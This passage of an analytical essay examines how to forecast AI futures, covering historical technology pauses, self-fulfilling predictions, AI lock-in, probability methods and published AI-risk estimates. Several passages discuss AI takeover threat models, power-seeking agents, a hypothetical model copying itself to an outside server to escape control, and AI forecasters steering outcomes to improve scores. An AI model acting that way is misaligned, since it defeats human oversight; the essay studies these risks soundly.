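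Determinism may therefore hold better over centuries than over decades. A society can refuse a technology for a long time, but competitors may eventually make it reconsider. Even a twenty-year delay would matter a great deal to anyone deciding what to do about AI.

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, treat the transformation as certain. Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, think it is likely if technology keeps advancing and superintelligence is feasible. Some sceptics make long-range forecasts of their own and expect growth to level off, while others doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead.

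According to Fisher and Severini, these camps disagree less about AI itself than about three broader questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can predict technology, and whether innovation will keep accelerating. Anyone who calls the transformation inevitable has to be certain about all three. Past forecasts give little reason for such certainty. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

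Fisher and Severini go too far in suggesting that none of the three questions has a scientific answer. Philosophers may never agree on whether a machine truly thinks, but a panel can test whether it does cognitive work better than human specialists. AI's recent proofs in mathematics are evidence on that narrower question, but they don't justify certainty about the pace of innovation in other fields.

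### Technologies that people halted or slowed

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. Scientists appear to have complied. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules, which the US authorities relaxed within a few years as the danger seemed smaller. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. The pause lasted only seven months, but it gave scientists time to agree on rules before the work spread.

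Human cloning has been on hold for much longer. Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people. Chinese researchers reported the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018, so the remaining obstacles are probably not only technical. Nobody has produced a verified human clone. But there is little pressure to break these bans, because a clone would give its maker no military advantage and probably little money.

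Biological weapons are a harder test, since states do see a use for them. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Russia did not admit this until 1992. The United States had given up the weapons without being conquered, but its main rival had cheated for two decades.

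AI offers profit and military power, so it would be much harder to halt than cloning. But inspectors could find a large training run more easily than a germ laboratory, because the biggest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city. That advantage will shrink if better methods let developers train powerful models on fewer chips.

These cases can't give us a base rate, because nobody has a full list of the technologies that people could have built but didn't, or of the failed attempts to stop one. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, made one such failed attempt. Jedlička describes its effects as mostly short-lived. Even without a base rate, a few clear successes are enough to refute the idea that people always build whatever they can.

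They also bear on part (c) of the example claim, that no feasible choice made from now on would prevent AI from taking deciding power. Governments have the means to close large data centres, on which the strongest models now depend, so that choice is feasible, even if unlikely. Part (c) is therefore hard to defend, even for someone who expects governments to do nothing.

### Predictions that change the outcome

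A reflexive prediction is one whose publication changes the chance that it comes true. The sociologist Robert Merton illustrated this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with an imaginary sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank can't pay its depositors, and they rush to withdraw their money. Because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, the bank fails. Those who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right.

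Merton also described two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each responds to the other's preparations with its own, and the growing stocks of weapons help cause the war both expected. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because it changes people's behaviour.

Such stories are easier to tell than to verify. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) proposes a counterfactual test of whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. Banks often fail because they are insolvent, in which case depositors' fears reflect the problem and don't cause it. Research on American bank runs shows that they could force sound banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily, but there is little evidence that they often destroyed such banks. During the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's story,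 the banks that failed had already been weaker than those that survived.

Experiments in other settings have shown that beliefs do change outcomes. Researchers told teachers early in the school year that certain pupils had high potential, but had chosen those pupils at random. On a later IQ test, 63% of them scored above the median of the other pupils, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. The effect is modest, and Biggs adds that teachers' expectations outside such experiments are usually accurate.

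### Can a published forecast be correct?

Even if publishing a forecast changes the outcome, a forecast can still be correct after people react to it. Herbert Simon and, separately, Grunberg and Modigliani showed this in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani's paper, *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices. If a forecaster announces a high price for wheat, for instance, farmers may plant more and so push the price down. Simon studied election polls, which may lead voters to join the likely winner or to help the underdog.

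Suppose an official body publishes a probability p that AI will cause a particular disaster by 2040, and the announcement leads people to take precautions. The true chance q might then be

q = 0.8 − 0.6p

If the body announces 0%, nobody takes precautions and the chance is 80%. If it announces 80%, the precautions cut the chance to 32%, so the forecast is far too high. A correct forecast has to equal the chance it produces:

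p = 0.8 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.8 and p = 0.5

The only correct public forecast is 50%. A body that didn't know the formula could approach it by announcing each result as its next forecast. After 80% led to 32%, it could announce 32%, which would lead to 61%, then 61%, which would lead to 44%, and so on. Each forecast would be 40% closer to 50% than the one before, as long as people kept reacting in the same way.

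A graph shows why a correct forecast exists whenever the true chance varies without jumps. Put p along the bottom and q up the side, both running from 0 to 1. A forecast is correct where the curve meets the diagonal line q = p. The curve can't be below the diagonal at p = 0, because no probability is negative, or above it at p = 1, because no probability exceeds 1. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Simon and the two economists used a more general result of this kind, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

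If the curve has a jump, it may never cross the diagonal. Suppose the government will shut down all large training runs if the published probability reaches 50%, and will otherwise do nothing. Suppose also that the true chance is 20% with a shutdown and 80% without one. Every forecast below 50% is then too low and every other forecast is too high, so no single public forecast can be correct, as with the computer whose printed prediction a woman always defied. But the official body could still publish two correct conditional forecasts, 80% if the government does nothing and 20% if it acts.

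Predictions that encourage what they predict cause a different problem. Suppose the chance of an AI race is 20% if the published forecast is below 50%, and 80% otherwise. Forecasts of 20% and 80% would then both be well calibrated. If the forecaster published 80%, nobody could tell from its accuracy that 20% would have been just as accurate and far less dangerous.

Scoring rules can also stop rewarding honesty. If announcing a probability p makes the true probability q = 0.2 + 0.6p, the only correct forecast is 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. Announcing 100% raises the true probability to only 80%, so the forecast is wrong, but its expected score is better, at 0.20. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore gains by making events more predictable. Treutlein and Hudson examine this danger in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, for an AI forecaster that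 tries to maximise its score. They argue that if training ignores the forecast's influence on events, it can lead the AI towards forecasts that match the probabilities they produce.

A forecaster can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. The economist J. S. Jordan, in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), found that even a well-behaved economy may have no correct public forecast unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) describes itself as a refutation of Simon. Others have objected that real quantities such as votes come in whole numbers, so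 the curve is actually made of steps, but in a large electorate the steps are too small to make much difference.

### Which way do predictions about AI push?

People who predict AI doom mostly hope to prevent it, so their predictions should tend to make it less likely. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement in which leading experts compared the risk of extinction from AI with that of nuclear war. Fisher and Severini recount that less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the experts' warnings when he proposed steps towards the global governance of AI. This shows that warnings can change what officials say, but not that the danger has fallen. If a warning did help prevent doom, it would be unfair to treat humanity's survival as evidence that the warning was wrong.

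A warning may have the opposite effect on someone who also thinks AI is inevitable. In a May 2015 email that later became public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December the two men and several others founded OpenAI, which gave Google a new rival. The email is good evidence of how they justified the decision, but it can't show that they would have acted differently if they had thought AI was avoidable.

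Predictions of a race seem more likely to fulfil themselves. Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe it is. The atomic bomb is a partial precedent. Many of the scientists who built it in the United States joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost everyone else stayed.

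Governments' language may add to the pressure. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports an earlier finding that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable. The paper also compares three manifestos and concludes that people who fear extinction, people who want to speed AI up and people who focus on its present harms all treat its path as fixed.

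That conclusion is stronger than the manifestos support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, asks for an "off switch" for AI development, which would be pointless if nobody could stop that development. The Distributed AI Research Institute defends people's right to refuse harmful systems in its manifesto about present harms.

None of these works measures how much the belief in a race speeds up AI development. To apply Biggs's test, researchers would need to know what companies would do if they stopped believing that rivals were close behind. If rivals really are close, changing that belief wouldn't remove the pressure for long.

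### The proposals to pace AI development

Events in 2026 offer a partial test. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the call. In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

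Amodei opposes a general pause, and his waiting period would delay superintelligence but not prevent it. If each generation of models took six months to develop and companies couldn't use the wait for other work, a wait of 60 to 90 days would make each generation take a third to a half longer. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) goes much further, proposing that people "close the gates" to human-level AI and superintelligence while building other kinds of AI.

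When competitors ask for a rule that would bind them all, each may prefer to slow down if the others do too. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits.

Suppose ten AI companies are all trackers, each willing to slow down if it expects at least six of the other nine to do so. If each expects eight others to slow down, all ten will, but if each expects only four, none will. Either expectation makes itself true, so a widely believed prediction that everyone will race could cause the race. A credible law could help by changing what each company expects of the others. The law would need stronger enforcement if some companies were hermits, which would see their rivals' restraint as a chance to get ahead.

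David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Even if he is right about their motives, the rules could still slow AI. A bigger doubt is whether companies and governments would accept what they would lose by slowing down, because calling for a slowdown is easy. Anyone who believes that nobody can slow AI should give a very low probability to a binding waiting period in the United States by the end of 2028. If such a law took effect and companies obeyed it, that would be strong evidence against the belief, but a failed bill would show only that one attempt had failed.

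### Could advanced AI fix the future in place?

Even if people can still choose now, they may not always be able to. Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change some feature of the world anymore, such as who rules or by what values. In milder cases, people can undo an early choice, but only at great expense. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The British Parliament settled a dispute over gauges in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped make the same gauge standard in the United States. Yet in 1886, railways across the American South, which had used a wider gauge, moved thousands of miles of rail about three inches inwards in two days.

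*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could make lock-in far more durable. Until now, rulers have died, their heirs have had other ideas, and officials, rebels or foreign armies have opposed them. An institution run by AI could avoid all this. It could store its founders' values as digital data, along with minds able to interpret them. Its AI officials would not grow old, and the institution could regularly compare them with the stored originals and replace any whose values had drifted.

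Digital copies can be extremely reliable. If an institution keeps three copies of its records, and a given bit has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in each copy between checks, the chance that it goes wrong in at least two copies is about three in a trillion. More copies would reduce it further. If the institution also had more economic and military power than all its rivals together, nobody could overthrow it from outside, and spreading its copies widely would protect it from natural disasters. Finnveden and his colleagues conclude that it would be technically feasible for such an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, but they don't argue that this will happen.

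If they are right, the distant future could become easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody today can say who would control such an institution or what its goals would be. But a forecaster who saw one firmly in place in 2200 could be fairly confident about who would rule in 3000.

That confidence would require the yearly risk of failure to be tiny. An institution with a 1% chance of losing control each year has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly chance is one in a million, it has a 99.9% chance of lasting a thousand years but only a 37% chance of lasting a million. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between risks this small for an institution that has never existed.

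Holden Karnofsky relied on the possibility of lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he concedes that it is one of the weakest parts of his case. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it.

An institution can preserve its instructions perfectly and still not know how to apply them. For example, its founders might have ordered it to protect their nation without saying who belongs to the nation once people can copy their minds. Stored copies of the founders could decide, but they might disagree with one another in a world so unlike their own. The institution would also need AI officials that reliably keep the goals it gives them, and developers can't yet ensure this. If developers never learn how, a misaligned AI might lock in its own goals instead.

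Future discoveries are a threat too, as Popper's argument suggests. Someone might find a way to corrupt every copy at once, or invent a weapon that the institution had not prepared for. The institution could ban research that might lead to such discoveries, but then it would fall behind any rival it had failed to eliminate.

Jedlička doubts that society would drift into permanent rule by AI. People who lose their jobs or their independence may organise against it, and AI is likely to spread differently through the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions are so different. Jedlička argues from historical parallels, such as the Luddites and the Reformation, and doesn't estimate how likely successful resistance is. Conflict and division would make a worldwide lock-in harder to establish. But they could also end with one side winning outright, and Finnveden and his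 colleagues' argument requires an uncontested winner.

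## Turning the evidence into a probability

To decide how much to worry about lock-in, or any other predicted AI future, people need at least a rough estimate of its probability. No standard method exists for this, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out for P(doom), so they have to use judgement to combine arguments, past cases and new evidence. A few simple calculations can at least keep their estimates consistent with one another.

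### Doubt about the argument itself

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for allowing for a possible mistake in an argument. If X is the outcome and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the upright bar means "given". Suppose an argument makes an outcome 99% likely. A reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the argument is sound, and would give the outcome a 20% chance if it is not. The reader's probability is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 75%. The 20% is usually the hardest number to choose, but here it matters less than the 70%. Replacing it with 5% gives 71%, and replacing it with 50% gives 84%.

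Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in arguments that a risk is small. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The possibility that an argument is flawed is therefore a reason not to be nearly certain either that AI is safe or that it will kill everyone.

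"Probing the Improbable" suggests estimating the chance that an argument is sound by assessing its theory, model and calculations separately. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heat. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the expected four to eight. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric. A reader who is 85% sure of a theory, 85% sure of the model if the theory is right, and 97% sure of the calculations if both are right should be about 70% sure that the whole argument is sound.

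Scientific papers are a rough comparison. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal checked papers as closely as the top journals do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Arguments about superintelligence deserve more doubt than a typical paper because nobody can yet run the experiment that would expose a mistake.

### Choosing among past cases

Past cases can supply a starting estimate, but an event belongs to many classes, and the estimate depends on which one is used. Part (a) of the example claim is that AI will beat leading specialists at almost all cognitive work by the end of 2035. The starting estimate is about 40% if this is treated as a thoughtful prediction about technology, but 10% or less if it is treated as a sweeping change derived from one big idea. Another possible class is predictions of human-level AI, and every one whose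 date has passed has failed. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that part of the problem disappears if people treat every probability as conditional on something, but he concedes that they still have to decide which class should guide their beliefs.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023), recommended looking at several reference classes. If their statistics agree, the estimate is probably about right, and if they disagree, the forecaster needs to think more. For part (a), they disagree badly, so the forecaster needs to ask why past predictions failed and whether the same cause still applies. Today's researchers have programs that can do many kinds of intellectual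 work, which researchers in 1960 did not. That is a reason to give the old failures less weight, but not to ignore them, since the researchers in 1960 also thought they had the right method.

Critics charge that people can always find a reference class that gives the answer they want. Someone who fears AI can point to the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, while someone who doesn't can point to predictions of the end of the world, none of which has come true. The mammal extinctions give a real base rate, but it is for animals meeting humans rather than humans meeting AI. The record of doomsday predictions could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

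Forecasters call a starting estimate from past cases the "outside view", and its good record comes from large sets of closely similar cases. Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* points out that people now use the same name for loose analogies, intuitions and the feeling that an idea sounds too strange, which have no such record. Kokotajlo wants people to drop the term and say which method they mean. A reviewer on the same page found the term useful and thought it was enough to ask people what they mean by it.

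Critics are right that forecasters can choose a reference class that suits their conclusion, but forecasters can make this harder to do. They can define a class before looking up how often the event happened in it, and they can include the class their opponents would choose. If the estimates still range from 10% to 40%, they should report that range.

### Updating on new evidence

New evidence changes a probability according to how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

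new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that the next generation of models will try to escape human control whenever it can. Then a team of testers catches one copying itself to an outside server, which the person considers ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds rise from 1:19 to 10:19, so the probability is now 10/29, or about 34%. A second finding of the same strength, from a different team testing a different model, would raise it to 84%. If the second team had only repeated the first team's test on the same model, its finding would add much less.

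People tend to consider how well the evidence fits the claim and forget to ask how well it fits the alternatives. If a badly written instruction would make a harmless model copy itself half as often as a dangerous one does, the evidence is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That raises the claim's probability from 5% to 9.5%. Raising it from 5% to 99% would take evidence 1,881 times as likely if the claim is true.

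We can use the same formula to check other people's changes of mind. Robins (2026) gives an estimate of 17.42% in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, up from 3.38% about a year earlier. Unless the earlier estimate was mistaken, that change requires evidence that is about six times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. That is plausible after a year of rapid progress, but two decimal places overstate the precision of an estimate that can move so far in a year.

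### Numbers for the example claim

The chance that the whole example claim is true equals the chance of (a), times the chance of (b) given (a), times the chance of (c) given (a) and (b). The following numbers are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

For (a), 40% is a reasonable starting probability. AI's recent progress might be two or three times as likely if (a) is true as if it is false, and multiplying the odds by 2.25 raises the probability to 60%.

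Part (b) is that AI systems will hold deciding power over major events by 2045. In the 25-year study, plausible political changes happened in 12% to 23% of cases. This change would have to happen in several large economies at once, which lowers its probability, but the estimate assumes that AI already beats leading specialists, which raises it. A middle figure might be 20%.

Part (c), the claim that no feasible choice made from now on would have prevented this, is the weakest because governments could close large data centres. It could still be true if, for instance, powerful models soon run on ordinary computers, so that closing data centres no longer helps. A probability of 10% seems generous.

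| | Sceptic | Middle | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The AI exists by the end of 2035 | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| (b) AI holds deciding power by 2045, given (a) | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| (c) Nobody could have prevented it, given (a) and (b) | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| All three | 0.03% | 1.2% | 13% |

Even the believer, who is fairly sure of (a) and undecided about (b), ends up at 13%. In the middle column, the chance of (a) and (b) together is 12%, but in nine-tenths of those cases people could have prevented the takeover. Someone with these views should therefore consider an AI takeover about ten times as likely as an unavoidable one.

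AI could also take power by 2045 without meeting the deadline in (a), perhaps because it reaches that level in 2038. If the chance of this is 5% when (a) is false, it adds 0.4 × 5%, or two percentage points, bringing the total chance that AI takes power by 2045 to 14%. This doesn't raise the probability of the example claim, which requires (a).

### Does splitting a claim make it look too unlikely?

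Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the best-known estimate of this kind. It concerns AI agents that make plans, understand how to gain power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. The estimate assigns a probability to each step in a sequence, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

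| By 2070 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Such agents are possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some agents in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
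| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's future potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Low and high guesses for the steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Small changes compound, so raising each of the first five figures by a fifth increases the total from 5% to 13%.

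Yudkowsky objects to the whole method. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes how, in August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump at most a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March Trump had passed four. Two more stages at 50% each would have given him a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

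Multiplying the chances of several stages can give far too low a probability when the same fact affects every stage. Suppose an outsider candidate must pass six stages, and there is an even chance that the party's voters are open to an outsider. If they are, the candidate has a 90% chance at each stage, and if they aren't, a 10% chance. Viewed from the start, each stage has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%, but the true chance of passing all six is 27%. A candidate who passes the first stage has probably found willing voters, so the chance rises to 82% at the second stage, 89% at the third, and about 90% at each later one. Multiplying the first stage's 50% by these later chances gives the correct 27%. People find the later chances hard to estimate because they have to imagine having already been surprised several times.

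Yudkowsky also warns that forecasters may treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it, and that they tend to avoid very high probabilities, so each added step lowers the total. Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, accepts these dangers but defends the method. Businesses use it to estimate what share of visitors to a website will buy something, and Kaufman says it works much better than guessing the final figure. But an online shop can measure how many visitors put an item in their basket and how many of those pay, and nobody has such data on superintelligence. Carlsmith makes a stronger case for the method by arguing that guessing the final figure directly can hide how many things have to happen.

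The dispute also affects lower estimates. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the chances of five stages and got a 2.6% chance of disaster from misaligned AI. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objects that the stages leave out some routes to disaster, such as people gradually losing power to AI. The figures may also depend on one another. The blogger gave ordinary training a 70% chance of being enough to align AI. If it wasn't, better methods had a 70% chance of working, and if those failed too, people had a 60% chance of shutting dangerous AIs down in time. But if ordinary training fails, the problem is probably harder than expected, which makes the two later safeguards less likely to work. Lowering both of their chances to 40% triples the total to 7.8%. Even at 2.6%, the blogger called the danger insane and wanted the world to do much more about it.

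Splitting can also raise a probability. Someone who cautiously gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each year ends up with a 63% chance of disaster within a century. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a similar problem with lists of alternative routes. If an AI has ten ways to defeat humanity, each with a 10% chance of success, its overall chance is 65% if they are independent, but much lower if one precaution would block most of them.

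Splitting a claim into parts is still useful despite these errors, but it takes care. The example claim requires all three parts, so a critic can dispute the figures but not the multiplication. Anyone who estimates (b) has to imagine a world in which AI has already advanced very fast. It also helps to estimate the whole claim directly and to estimate its opposite in stages. If these estimates imply very different probabilities for the claim, at least one of them is wrong.

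### Risks that accumulate

By the compounding formula, constant yearly risks add up as follows:

| Risk each year | Over 10 years | Over 25 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 40% | 87% |

People often adjust their probabilities too little for the length of time a forecast covers. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that someone who has judged a government aggressive may keep that judgement fixed and give nearly the same probability for 25 years as for five. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance within five years and a 60% chance within 25. If the event doesn't happen in the first five years, these figures imply only a 20% chance that it will happen in the next twenty. If the yearly risk stayed constant, that chance would be 94%. The risk from AI might fall this sharply if developers learn to control it, but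 a forecaster who expects that should state the assumption.

The table also assumes that the forecaster knows the yearly risk. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The risk over a century is then the average of 9.5% and 87%, or about 48%, not the 65% that comes from compounding the average yearly risk of 1.05%. Each year without a disaster also makes the lower rate more likely to be the true one. After fifty such years, its probability would have risen from 50% to 72%.

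### What could justify 99%

A well-tested law can justify 99% confidence if the forecaster knows that its conditions hold, as when predicting an eclipse. Many independent repetitions can too. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients recover from a minor operation doesn't need a deep theory to be confident that the next patient will recover.

A forecaster's record could also support a probability of 99%. That would take about 300 comparable forecasts without a miss, by the same reasoning that required 29 in a row for 90%, and the forecasts must not all depend on the same trend. Nobody has anything like this record for predictions about the long-term effects of a new technology.

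Independent arguments can help when no such record exists. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle-smashing machine near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Ord and colleagues describe a safety study that gave three arguments against this. First, several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If those theories are wrong, the black hole should still keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays hitting the Earth would already have caused the same disaster. If that is wrong too, the survival of very dense old stars suggests that such black holes grow too slowly to matter. If each argument had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a thousand.

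The arguments for AI doom don't yet support one another in this way. The comparison with evolution, the claim that most goals would lead an AI to seek power, and the claim that a superintelligence would win a conflict are mostly steps in one argument, so a mistake in any of them weakens the conclusion. Arguments that AI will certainly turn out well have the same problem if they all assume that developers will keep finding faults before they become dangerous.

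### Why 22 people kept disagreeing

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. The worried participants were specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

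A worried group and a sceptical group forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, which the organisers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some participants changed their estimates because of events rather than arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because the public and policymakers had begun to pay attention to the danger.

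Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's case well. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of it. One of the best early signs the groups found was whether independent testers would discover, by 2030, an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was likely to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants.

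The two groups didn't even disagree much about whether very capable AI would arrive. The sceptics' median chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. They differed on four other points:

- how long it would then take for AI to become far better than people at everything that matters;
- how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
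- how hard it would be, even for an advanced AI, to kill everyone;
- how well society would respond.

Much of the disagreement between the worried group and the sceptics is about timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, to a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including lasting misery and the loss of half the population.

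The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from what happens to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives. AI has since advanced faster than superforecasters expected in the 2022 tournament, which is a reason to doubt the sceptics' date of 2450. It is weaker evidence about whether AIs will want to harm people or how hard it would be to kill everyone.

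Readers can't settle the matter by averaging these figures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against directly combining estimates that have different conditions, deadlines or outcomes. Carlsmith estimated the chance of humanity permanently losing power by 2070, while the 22 participants estimated the chance of extinction or collapse by 2100. A later panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, considered a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people. The same person could give very different answers to these three questions without being inconsistent.

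### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters have no way to justify a probability of extinction by AI to a sceptic. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to be used this way. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links the two, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Kapoor and Narayanan call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

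Personal judgements vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, forecasts of extinction by AI before 2100 ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages, according to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect specialists and superforecasters less, but nobody in the discussion knew how much less.

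A good track record doesn't solve the problem either. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score, so a forecaster could exaggerate every tiny risk without anyone noticing. This applies to telling 1% from one in a million, but much less to telling 20% from 0.1%. Someone who gave twenty independent dangers a 20% chance each, and saw none of them happen, would already look badly wrong. But we don't have twenty dangers that resemble extinction by AI.

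They also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it and to spend time with others who agree. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem. They argue that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom based on a number that nobody can justify to them. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger.

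Aryeh Englander replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that policies should also work well if the risk is high. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, by Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecast-collecting organization Metaculus, defends giving probabilities to such events. A summary posted under it adds that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. This benefit applies mainly to forecasts that someone can score.

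*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is itself a choice. The engineers who warned NASA before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986 were right to speak up, even though they had no large statistical trials to rely on. An opponent might reply that this reasoning would demand action on any big enough threat, however absurd. The paper answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That works against someone who accepts a probability of at least a few per cent, but not against Kapoor and Narayanan, who reject the numbers.

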